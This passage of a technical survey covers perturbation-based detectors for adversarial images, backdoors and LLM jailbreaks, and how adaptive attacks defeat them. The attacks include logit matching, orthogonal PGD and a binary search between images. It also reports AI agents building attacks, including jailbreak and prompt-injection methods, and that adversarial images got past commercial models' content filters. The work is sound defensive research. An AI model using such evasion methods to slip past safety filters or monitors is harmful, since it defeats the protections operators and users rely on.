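A perturbation that is too small changes no outputs, and one that is too large changes all of them. The flat-boundary formula shows both failures. The table gives the share of noisy copies whose label changes for an adversarial image 0.05 from the boundary and an ordinary image 0.5 from it.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Adversarial image | Ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
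| 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 31% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 31% |

A tester can narrow the range of suitable perturbations using only clean inputs. A test for instability needs a perturbation that leaves the output unchanged for most clean inputs, while a test for stability, such as STRIP, needs one that changes the output for nearly all of them.

Choosing within that range usually takes examples of attacks, and a tester who uses only one kind may pick a perturbation that detects few others. In JAILGUARD's experiments, replacing words with synonyms detected 96.8% of prompts from TAP, an attack that rewrites requests. A tester with only TAP prompts might have chosen this edit, even though it did worse than most other edits on attacks built from human-written templates and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of ordinary prompts.

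A safer method is to collect several different kinds of attacks and hold one out. The tester compares perturbation sizes on the remaining attacks, each at the same false positive rate, and picks the size whose lowest detection rate on any of those attacks is highest. The tester then measures detection on the held-out attack and repeats the process with a different attack held out. The clean inputs used to set the threshold should be separate from those used for the final measurement.

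Some perturbations, such as mirroring an image, have no size to tune. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared a classifier's probabilities for an image and its mirror image. This detected Carlini–Wagner attacks on ImageNet with an area under the ROC curve of 0.966. Enlarging the image by 5% instead gave 0.964, and changing its brightness curve gave 0.941. On CIFAR-10, training the classifier on mirrored images made no meaningful difference to detection by mirroring, although such training might be expected to make the comparison uninformative.

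### Ordinary inputs that look manipulated

The mirror test also reacts to images that a classifier gets wrong without any attack. On ImageNet, it separated these mistakes from correctly classified images with an area under the curve of 0.852. The classifier was 81% accurate, so it would mislabel about 190,000 of a million similar images, far more than the 100 attacks in the earlier example.

The classifier's confidence may help sort these alarms. Confidence alone detected ordinary mistakes with an area of 0.842, almost as well as the mirror test. But on CIFAR-10 it did no better than chance against attacks that aimed for a confident wrong answer. An unstable image is therefore more suspicious when the classifier is confident in its label, although an attack that stops just past the decision boundary also produces low confidence.

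**Data from a changed source.** A new camera or a foggy week can change the scores of clean images. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) applied an adversarial-image detector to CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. At every level of damage, the scores were distributed differently for images where the damage hurt the classifier's predictions than for images where it did not. The paper presents this difference as a useful warning that the data have changed, but an operator looking for attackers would get false alarms.

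Not every detector reacts this way. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy for its detector on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. That result covers only one kind of corruption. If half the test inputs were attacks, the reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3%.

Simulated data can differ from real data in the same way. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a detector trained only on simulated physics events flagged some real, clean events as adversarial. That detector is a trained network, but a threshold calibrated on simulations could cause the same false alarms. Operators should recalibrate the threshold when the source of their inputs changes.

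A clean image can look like a triggered one if it has a feature so strong that blending can't hide it, such as a bright shape on a plain background. Some clean images score close to zero on STRIP. When Gao and colleagues tested the faint cartoon-cat trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.0035 bits and the highest triggered score was 0.0024 bits. That gap is too narrow for a defender to find without triggered images.

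**Borderline prompts.** Some harmless requests resemble harmful ones. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives two examples, a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. A model may refuse some altered copies of such a prompt and answer others, which is the reaction JAILGUARD and Gradient Cuff test for.

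Calibration on everyday questions will not reveal this problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) evaluated two defenses that refused fewer than 1% of science, math and coding questions on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, they refused 20.6% and 28.3%, compared with 12.2% for the undefended model. Neither defense is a perturbation test, but the same check would work for a perturbation test. According to *TERM* (2026), XSTest has 250 such prompts, and a similar set called OKTest has 300 for testing and 50 held out.

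The operator should report the false positive rate on borderline prompts separately. If 1% of harmless prompts are borderline and a test flags all of them but no other harmless prompts, its overall false positive rate is 1%, but it blocks everyone who asks a borderline question.

### The tests compared

The table lists the main tests with the settings described earlier, plus SmoothLLM and erase-and-check for comparison.

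| Test | Perturbation | Suspicious reaction | Runs on altered inputs | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Fewer color levels, smoothing | Probabilities change | 3 | Class probabilities | The attack depends on fine detail |
| Mirror test | Horizontal flip | Probabilities change | 1 | Class probabilities | Correct labels survive mirroring |
| Log-odds test | Random noise | Logits shift toward another class | Hundreds | Logits | Noise partly undoes the attack |
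| Yu and colleagues' test | Noise, then a new attack | Unstable under noise, or too hard to attack | Up to 1,000 or more gradient steps | Gradients | Ordinary images resist noise but lie near a boundary |
| STRIP | Blending with clean images | Too stable | 10–100 | Class probabilities | The trigger survives blending and works on any image |
| SCALE-UP | Brightening | Too stable | 5 | Labels | The trigger survives brightening |
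| TeCo | 15 kinds of corruption | Uneven stability | Up to 75 | Labels | Corruptions affect the trigger unequally |
| SmoothLLM | Character edits | Most copies fail to jailbreak the model | 10 | Responses | A few edits break the attack |
| Erase-and-check | Erasing tokens | A filter flags any version | 20 filter runs for a 20-token suffix | A safety filter | The harmful request is separate from the suffix |
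| JAILGUARD | Character edits, translation | Responses diverge | 8 | Responses | Ordinary answers stay similar |
| Gradient Cuff | Noise on embeddings | Refusal rate changes steeply | Up to 100 | Embeddings | Refusal is less certain near a jailbreak |
| MELON | Removing the user's request | Tool calls stay the same | 1 per agent step | The agent's inputs and tool calls | Ordinary actions depend on the user's request |

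## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

A calibrated threshold sets how many ordinary inputs a test flags, but not how many attacks it catches, because an attacker who knows the test can search for inputs that score on the safe side of the threshold. Researchers have studied this search most thoroughly for images, where it has defeated nearly every detector they tested.

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers in 2017. They first used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. One of them, which examines the network's internal layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. They then designed attacks to evade the detectors and got past all ten. Five offered no extra protection, three forced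 the attacker to make slightly larger changes to the image, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

The detector that held up best is like a perturbation test, but it perturbs the network instead of the input. It runs the image about 30 times with random parts of the network switched off (dropout) and flags the image if the outputs vary. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks designed without knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack combined the detector's score and the classifier's logits in a single function, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to the score, which is computed from probabilities and guided the search poorly. Their second attack ignored the score and looked for an image that many random versions of the network would all misclassify in the same way, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The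 attacker knew the same things about the same detector in both attempts, but researchers who had stopped after the first would have reported a fairly robust defense.

### The order of an evaluation

An evaluation against an adaptive attacker has five steps.

1. State what the attacker knows and can change. For images, the usual attacker knows the network, the test and its thresholds, but not the random numbers that the test will draw, and can change each pixel only up to a limit. A backdoor attacker may also control the training.
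2. Write down what passing the test requires, with the threshold set for a stated false positive rate.
3. Turn the wrong label and the passing score into an objective that a search can improve, and optimize for both together. If the test is random, average over many draws.
4. Examine the failed attempts to see which requirement they missed, and change the objective.
5. Report the share of attempts that meet every requirement when the test draws new random numbers.

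If $T$ is the test's score, $\tau$ its threshold and $y$ the true label, the attacker needs an image $x'$ that satisfies

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad T(x') < \tau .$$

The first condition means that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector is standard in security and is known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and Wagner point out that testing an attacker with partial knowledge is informative only if the oblivious attack fails and the attack with full knowledge succeeds. If the oblivious attack works, the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, and if full knowledge isn't enough, partial knowledge won't be either.

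The third step causes the most trouble. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen published defenses they examined, although nearly all of the designers had already run their own adaptive attacks. Several of the designers' attacks used an objective that could improve without the attack getting any closer to succeeding. One defense, for example, has a detector for each class and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. The attack can do this by raising every class's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged.

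Raising the limit on how much the attacker can change an input is an easy way to check whether the search for attacks is working. With a limit of 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every handwritten digit into the same gray square. If many attacks still fail at that limit, the search isn't working.

### Breaking the log-odds test

The adaptive attack lowered the log-odds test's detection rate to 71.4% using the method that had beaten dropout, averaging over 100 noisy copies at each step. Roth and colleagues also tried optimizing against the test's own score, but this worked less well. They concluded that an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade it.

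Tramèr and colleagues asked why these attacks failed. Before standardization, the test's statistic for the predicted class $y$ and a rival class $z$ is the average shift in the gap between their logits. It has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g_{y,z}(x,\eta)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)]}_{\text{noise term}} + \underbrace{f_y(x)-f_z(x)}_{\text{confidence term}} .$$

The noise term is large when noise tends to push the image into the rival class. The confidence term is large when the network assigns high confidence to its prediction before any noise is added. For a natural image, the two terms nearly cancel. The table continues the earlier example of a classifier that sorts images into cat, dog and fox, with cat as the rival class. The threshold corresponds to a shift of 2.2, and the numbers are again invented.

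| Image labeled "dog" | Confidence term | Noise term | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph of a dog | 4.0 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| PGD | 15.0 | −9.0 | 6.0 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 15.0 | −12.0 | 3.0 |
| Logits matched to a natural dog | 4.0 | −3.2 | 0.8 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so its confidence term is small but noise often restores the original class. PGD keeps raising the network's confidence after the label has changed, which makes the confidence term abnormally large. Averaging over noise, as Roth and colleagues did, lowers the noise term but does not reduce the excess confidence.

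Tramèr and colleagues therefore stopped maximizing confidence. They picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a small change that would give the attacked image the same logits, by minimizing

$$\lVert \mathbf{f}(x') - \mathbf{f}(x_t)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the full list of logits. This attack always fooled the classifier. The test caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and only 10% when it used ten. Using more sources made detection worse because an ordinary image then has more chances to fail, and the operator has to loosen each threshold to keep the false positive rate fixed. When the attack also matched the logits averaged over noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the test's false positive rate. Roth and colleagues had averaged over noise too, but with an objective that still rewarded overconfidence.

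Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. They matched the average logits of natural images in the target class, both with and without noise, instead of copying one natural image. The table gives the log-odds test's detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. Noise strength is on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1.

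| Noise strength | Attack that ignores the test | Same attack, averaged over noise | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column shows how robust the test can look against an adaptive attack with the wrong objective.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defense. They trained a neural network to recognize the logits of their own attack images, and it caught 62.7% of them. After they adapted the attack to this detector, the detector caught only 1.7%. Repeated rounds of attacking and retraining produced a detector that caught 2.9%. All three figures are for a false positive rate of 5%, so in the last two cases the detector flagged attack images less often than ordinary images.

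### Passing two conditions at once

Yu and colleagues' test is harder to attack with a single objective, because to pass, an image must be stable under noise and also easy to push into another class. Their adaptive attack added four objectives. Such sums are hard to optimize because one term can dominate the others.

Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method. They first ran PGD for 100 steps to get an adversarial image $x'$ in which the network had high confidence. Such an image passes the noise condition but fails the other one. They then looked along the straight line between the original image $x$ and this one:

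$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x .$$

Suppose the label changes at $\alpha = 0.4$. An image at 0.41 fails the noise condition, and the image at 1 is too hard to attack, but an image at 0.6 may pass both conditions. A binary search can find such an image. It moves toward the original if the current image is too hard to attack, and toward $x'$ if noise disturbs the image too much. (The paper reverses these two moves, which must be a mistake, because $\alpha = 0$ is the original image.) If an image fails both conditions, the attacker generates a new $x'$ and starts again. Tramèr and colleagues had first tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$ for each image, but this took several minutes and sometimes missed a narrow range of values that pass.

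The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the test detected none of the images. The flat-boundary formula had already suggested that an image could tolerate noise while lying near a boundary. The attack used a simple search to find such images that the classifier mislabels.

An unusual implementation probably weakened the test as well. Standard PGD under a per-pixel limit uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so its steps are all similar in size. Yu and colleagues' version used the raw gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the network is confident than when it is undecided. The number of steps was therefore a poor measure of the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues expected the standard version would have been a better test, but left open how well it would resist attack.

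### What the tests had detected

Both tests had picked up features of particular attacks. A network can misclassify an image without being excessively confident and without the image being right at the decision boundary. Those features come from the objectives that PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack use.

The same is true of the cones described earlier, in which the original class surrounds an adversarial image. Hosseini and colleagues plotted the region around their logit-matched images and found no cone, and the images were nearly as stable under noise as natural ones. The overfitting that Roth and colleagues suspected is therefore a property of common attacks, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing another objective.

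Carlini and Wagner found a cruder example among the ten detectors, one that separated natural from adversarial handwritten digits by a statistical pattern in the pixels. The pattern came from the edges of the pictures, which are almost always completely black in natural images but carry faint marks after standard attacks. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the edges unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the pattern did not distinguish natural from adversarial images.

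Hosseini and colleagues argue that these properties are easy to imitate because they have little to do with how the network classifies. Training rewards correct labels but doesn't ensure that only correctly labeled images react to noise in the usual way, so an attacker can look for mislabeled images that do. To answer this argument, a designer would have to show that no mislabeled image within the attacker's reach has a normal score. The argument doesn't prove that every perturbation test must fail.

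### A more general attack

The attacks on both tests required close study of each. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that transfers more easily between detectors. The usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum, $L(x') + \lambda T(x')$, where $L$ measures how far the classifier is from the attacker's chosen label. If $\lambda$ is too small, the test detects the image, and if it is too large, the image keeps its correct label. The right value may also change during the search. A poor choice leads to what the paper calls perturbation waste, in which the attack uses its limited change on a requirement it has already met.

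Their first remedy is to work on one requirement at a time. If the image doesn't yet have the attacker's label, the next step improves the label. If it does, the next step lowers the detection score. The two goals often pull in opposite directions, however, so each step can undo the previous one. The orthogonal version removes the conflicting part. When it works on the label, it uses

$$u = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla T}{\lVert\nabla T\rVert^2}\,\nabla T ,$$

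and it swaps the roles of $L$ and $T$ when it works on the score. For an image with only two pixels, suppose $\nabla L = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla T = (0, -1)$. Then $u = (3, 0)$, so the attack changes only the first pixel. This improves the label and, for a small enough step, leaves the detection score where it was.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on four published detectors, with a limit of 0.01 on the change to each color value and a false positive rate of 5%. Earlier attacks had succeeded at most 13% of the time against any of these detectors. The better of the two versions succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time, and always succeeded when the limit was raised to 0.031, about 8/255. The detector most like a perturbation test compares the network's output with that of a second network, which receives the image after a wavelet transform. At the lower limit, the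 success rate against this detector rose from at most 9% to 93%. Neither version was better on every detector. On one that uses the network's internal activity, the simpler version succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal one 37%, so an evaluator should run both.

Bryniarski and colleagues' attack needs a gradient for the detection score. An attacker can get one for the log-odds test by averaging over noise, but Yu and colleagues' test counts attack steps, and that count has no gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack to a new detector without adapting it.

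### Robust classifiers, hidden noise and few queries

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images with their correct labels, makes logit matching harder. Tramèr and colleagues expect that their attack would probably fail against the log-odds test on such a network, but they leave the question open. Their results on a related defense, the one that trains a detector for each class on adversarial images, give some idea of what to expect. At a false positive rate of 5%, a better attack reduced accuracy on attacked images from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. More attack steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so some of the robustness was real. But 37% is lower than the accuracy that adversarial training achieves without a detector.

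Adding a defense to adversarial training can undo some of the training's benefit. One of the thirteen defenses deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone kept over 40% with the same type of network. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained wide ResNet classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the normal one.

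Hidden randomness gives limited protection because an attacker who can't know which random numbers the test will draw can still look for an image that passes for most of them. Against dropout on CIFAR-10, this required changes about five times as large, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization the most promising direction in 2017, but in 2020 the log-odds test, which also relies on random noise, detected none of the final attack images.

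If the test draws new noise for each submission, an attacker can also resubmit the same image until it passes. An operator could prevent this by deriving the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same noise. But the attacker could still get new noise by changing a single pixel.

An attacker who can't see the network and can submit only a few queries has a harder task. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that no earlier work had studied the log-odds test against attackers who can only query it. Such attackers can often develop their attack on a substitute network. Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout-protected networks on different sets of handwritten digits and attacked only the first. Of the images that succeeded against the first network, 90% also succeeded against the second, and 98% did when the changes were 15% larger.

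In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial systems using public CLIP models as substitutes. They altered images to fool the CLIP models, then gave the images to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past content filters. The altered images still worked after common kinds of degradation, such as being screenshotted. A test that looks for fragile labels would probably miss many of them, although the study did not try one. The attack needed fairly large changes. In the identity experiments, it almost never worked with a limit of 4/255, and some changes were visible at the 8/255 used in most of the tests.

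Limiting queries also does little if the attacker can test attacks elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker facing a defense that stops 95% of attempts can try variants through an API or a private account and publish only one that works.

### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to fit the defense. They had good evidence from the tools of the time. AutoAttack, the leading automated attack, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to detectors.

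AI agents can now read about a defense and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the paper and code for each of 75 defenses against adversarial images and asked for images that would defeat them. Of these defenses, 51 were implementations from real research projects, and 24 were simplified versions written as exercises. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them. In the conference version, published later that year, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations.

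Some of the defenses already had published attacks that broke them, which the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate, so memorization probably explains little of the result. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, and that breaking a defense in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the method itself.

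By March 2026, agents were also developing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave them a library of existing attacks on language models and a script that scored each new method under a fixed computing budget. The agents proposed, tested and revised methods without human help. Their methods significantly outperformed more than 30 existing ones in jailbreaking and prompt injection tests. Agents that started without the library did much worse, so those with it were mainly improving on known ideas. The attacks required full access to the models, and the experiment did not target perturbation tests.

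The 2020 conclusion no longer holds in general, although it still describes fixed tools fairly well. The 37% figure comes from 2025 models and probably understates what agents could do by late 2026. Before deploying a detector, an operator can run such an agent against it. One reproducible break is enough to reject a claim of robustness, but a failed run may only mean that the agent chose a poor objective, as Roth and colleagues did.

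## What reliable detection would imply

Even if a detector survives every attack its designers try, a better attack may exist. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge such a detector without attacking it. Anyone with a reliable detector could, in principle, use it to build a classifier that labels adversarial images correctly. After years of work on such classifiers, researchers know roughly how good the best ones are. If a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than these, its designers have probably overestimated the detector.

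### From a detector to a classifier

In Tramèr's theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust for an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. A detector that rejects everything is therefore not robust. A plain classifier cannot reject, so it is robust only if it labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ correctly. Robust accuracy $A$ is the share of images for which a system is robust.

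The theorem states that a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance $\epsilon$ yields a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at half that distance:

$$A_{\text{classifier}}(\epsilon/2) \ge A_{\text{detector}}(\epsilon).$$

The classifier handles an incoming image $\hat x$ in three steps.

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
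3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust for $x$ and an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ around $\hat x$ contains $x$, which the detector accepts, so there is always an accepted image to find. This ball lies inside the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, because an image at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$ is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. Every image that the detector accepts in the larger ball gets the right label, so the classifier returns the right label.

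For example, suppose images lie along a line, with a photograph of a cat at 0. The detector labels images up to 3 "cat", rejects those between 3 and 9, and labels those beyond 9 "dog", so it is robust at distance 8. If an attacker moves the photograph to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and can only return "cat". If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and might return "dog". The guarantee therefore holds only up to half the detector's distance.

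Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender writes 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets an invalid word such as 011 and knows that something went wrong. The receiver can repair the message by choosing the nearest valid word, but only if a single digit flipped. In Tramèr's construction, the accepted images correspond to the valid words.

### Why an impractical classifier still matters

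Nobody could run this classifier, because its search space is too large. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, each of an image's 3,072 color values can take nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to search. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted images.

Tramèr argues that the result is informative anyway, because nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by spending more time on each image. Robustness seems to be limited mainly by training data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the resulting networks do much worse on new images. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so record robustness would be surprising even if the classifier were impractically slow. This argument would weaken if someone found a way to turn computing time into robustness, which may yet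 happen.

Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier for a task can exceed a certain robust accuracy at distance $\epsilon$, no detector can exceed it at $2\epsilon$. (The paper gives $\epsilon/2$ here, which must be a slip.) Limits that concern only computing time do not carry over.

### Testing the worst change instead of a random one

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector is itself a perturbation test, which rejects an image if any change within $\epsilon/2$ would alter the label the classifier gives it.

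If this test accepts an attacked image $\hat x$ with the wrong label, then every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ has that wrong label, including the image halfway between $\hat x$ and the original $x$. The halfway image is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier was not robust for $x$.

The test is limited by how well the classifier already resists attack, because the test rejects every clean image that an attacker could push across a decision boundary. The best CIFAR-10 classifier listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attacks limited to 8/255. Using that limit as the search radius would give a detector with a robust accuracy of at most 75.28% at 16/255. The detector would also reject at least 18.3% of all clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

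The test would be useless with an ordinary network. Roth and colleagues found that natural images were, on average, closer to the nearest boundary than adversarial ones were, so a worst-case search would tend to reject the natural images first. A noise test avoids this problem because random noise rarely reaches the nearest boundary, but for the same reason it can pass a mislabeled image that lies close to a boundary.

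Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built a practical version of the worst-case test in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, using adversarially trained classifiers and replacing the exhaustive search with ten PGD steps. For CIFAR-10 they chose a radius of about 1.4/255, at which the test rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images. If the search were exhaustive, an accepted image with the wrong label would have to lie at least that far inside the wrong region. To withstand attacks of 8/255, the detector would therefore need a classifier robust at 6.6/255. With a radius of 4/255, robustness at 4/255 would be enough, but the test would reject more clean images.

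The better of the two detectors had a robust accuracy of 57.1% at 8/255 against attacks designed for it. Rejecting images on which the same kind of classifier had low confidence gave 50.0%. The gain is modest and comes with no guarantee, because a PGD search can miss a label change.

These figures count every rejected attack as a success for the defender. Chen and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over. If rejecting an altered image counted as a failure, the detector's robust accuracy would be at most 45.9%. An attacker who wants to disrupt a service may succeed just by getting inputs rejected.

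### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the robust accuracy it implied as at least

$$1 - F - M - E,$$

where $F$ is the false positive rate, $M$ the share of attacks that the detector misses, and $E$ the classifier's error rate on clean images. This estimate is cautious because one image can count toward more than one kind of error. Tramèr then compared each claim with a leading robust classifier at half the distance.

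The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers 2 to 74 percentage points more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% against changes with a Euclidean length of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Another claim, for handwritten digits, allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, which is enough for an attacker to turn one digit into another.

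Four of the 14 detectors were perturbation tests: feature squeezing, the log-odds test, Yu and colleagues' test, and a test by Jha and colleagues that masks the pixels that most influence the label.

| Test | Data | Largest change | Robust accuracy claimed | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Length 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per color value | At least 66% | 79% |
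| Yu and colleagues' test | ImageNet | 26/255 per color value | At least 7% | 5% |
| Jha and colleagues' test | ImageNet | 2/255 per color value | At least 30% | 55% |

The log-odds test and Jha and colleagues' test, both perturbation tests, were the only two detectors whose claims were not too good to be true. The check can expose exaggerated claims, but passing it is no evidence that a detector with more modest claims works. Adaptive attacks later cut the log-odds test's detection rate to zero.

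The outcome also depends on which of the designers' figures goes into the formula. On a network with a 3.8% error rate, the log-odds test had a false positive rate of 0.2% and missed 0.9% of attacks by attackers who did not know about it. Those figures imply a robust accuracy of about 95%, far above the best classifier's 79%. The 66% in the table probably comes from results against an attacker who knew about the test.

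Classifiers have improved since, but not enough to make all the claims plausible. Bunzel took the best results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest model dates from 2024.

| Data | Largest change | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per color value | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.5 | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per color value | 62.12% |

At least four of the 12 claims would still imply a record-breaking classifier. For example, one detector's claimed 81% at 20/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255. The best classifier on the leaderboard reaches 75.28% at 8/255, which is an easier limit.

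Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. Tramèr found a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. Allowing a system to reject images therefore seems to let it handle changes about twice as large, which is useful but much less than was claimed for many detectors.

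The equivalence applies to a model that stays fixed after training. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined rejection with training on the unlabeled, possibly attacked test images. They reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best fixed classifier they cited. A fixed classifier has since scored slightly above 73.9%.

### A guarantee from random noise

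Random noise can also provide a guarantee if the operator uses randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move an image to change this vote. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the vote stays the same for every change shorter than

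$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ in the flat-boundary formula. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each color value by about 2.7/255.

In the proof, the worst case among all two-class classifiers that label 99% of the noisy copies "cat" is the one with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. If the attacker moves the image by a distance $t$, this classifier's probability of "cat" falls to $\Phi(2.33 - t/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $t$ reaches $2.33\sigma$, or 0.58. For any other such classifier, the probability is at least as high. The result assumes nothing about the network, and these probabilities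 alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The vote can also serve as a detector. Suppose an operator rejects any image unless at least 99% of its noisy copies agree, and a clean photograph of a cat passes as "cat". Every image within 0.58 of the photograph then gets the vote "cat". If an attacked image passes as "dog", every image within 0.58 of it gets the vote "dog". No image can get both votes, so the attacked image must be at least 1.16 from the photograph.

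This is close to the simple test that counts label changes, but with a guarantee. Getting that guarantee means accepting many false alarms. At this noise level, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labeled 67% of images correctly, but only 49% correctly with a radius of at least 0.5. The detector would therefore reject or mislabel more than half of ordinary photographs. The guaranteed radius is also too small for some common attacks, since a limit of 8/255 per color value allows a change about three times as long on CIFAR-10.

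The operator has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, which shrinks the radius further. The table shows the largest radius the operator can guarantee with 99.9% confidence at $\sigma = 0.25$ when every copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
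| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one.

### A constant answer can be wrong

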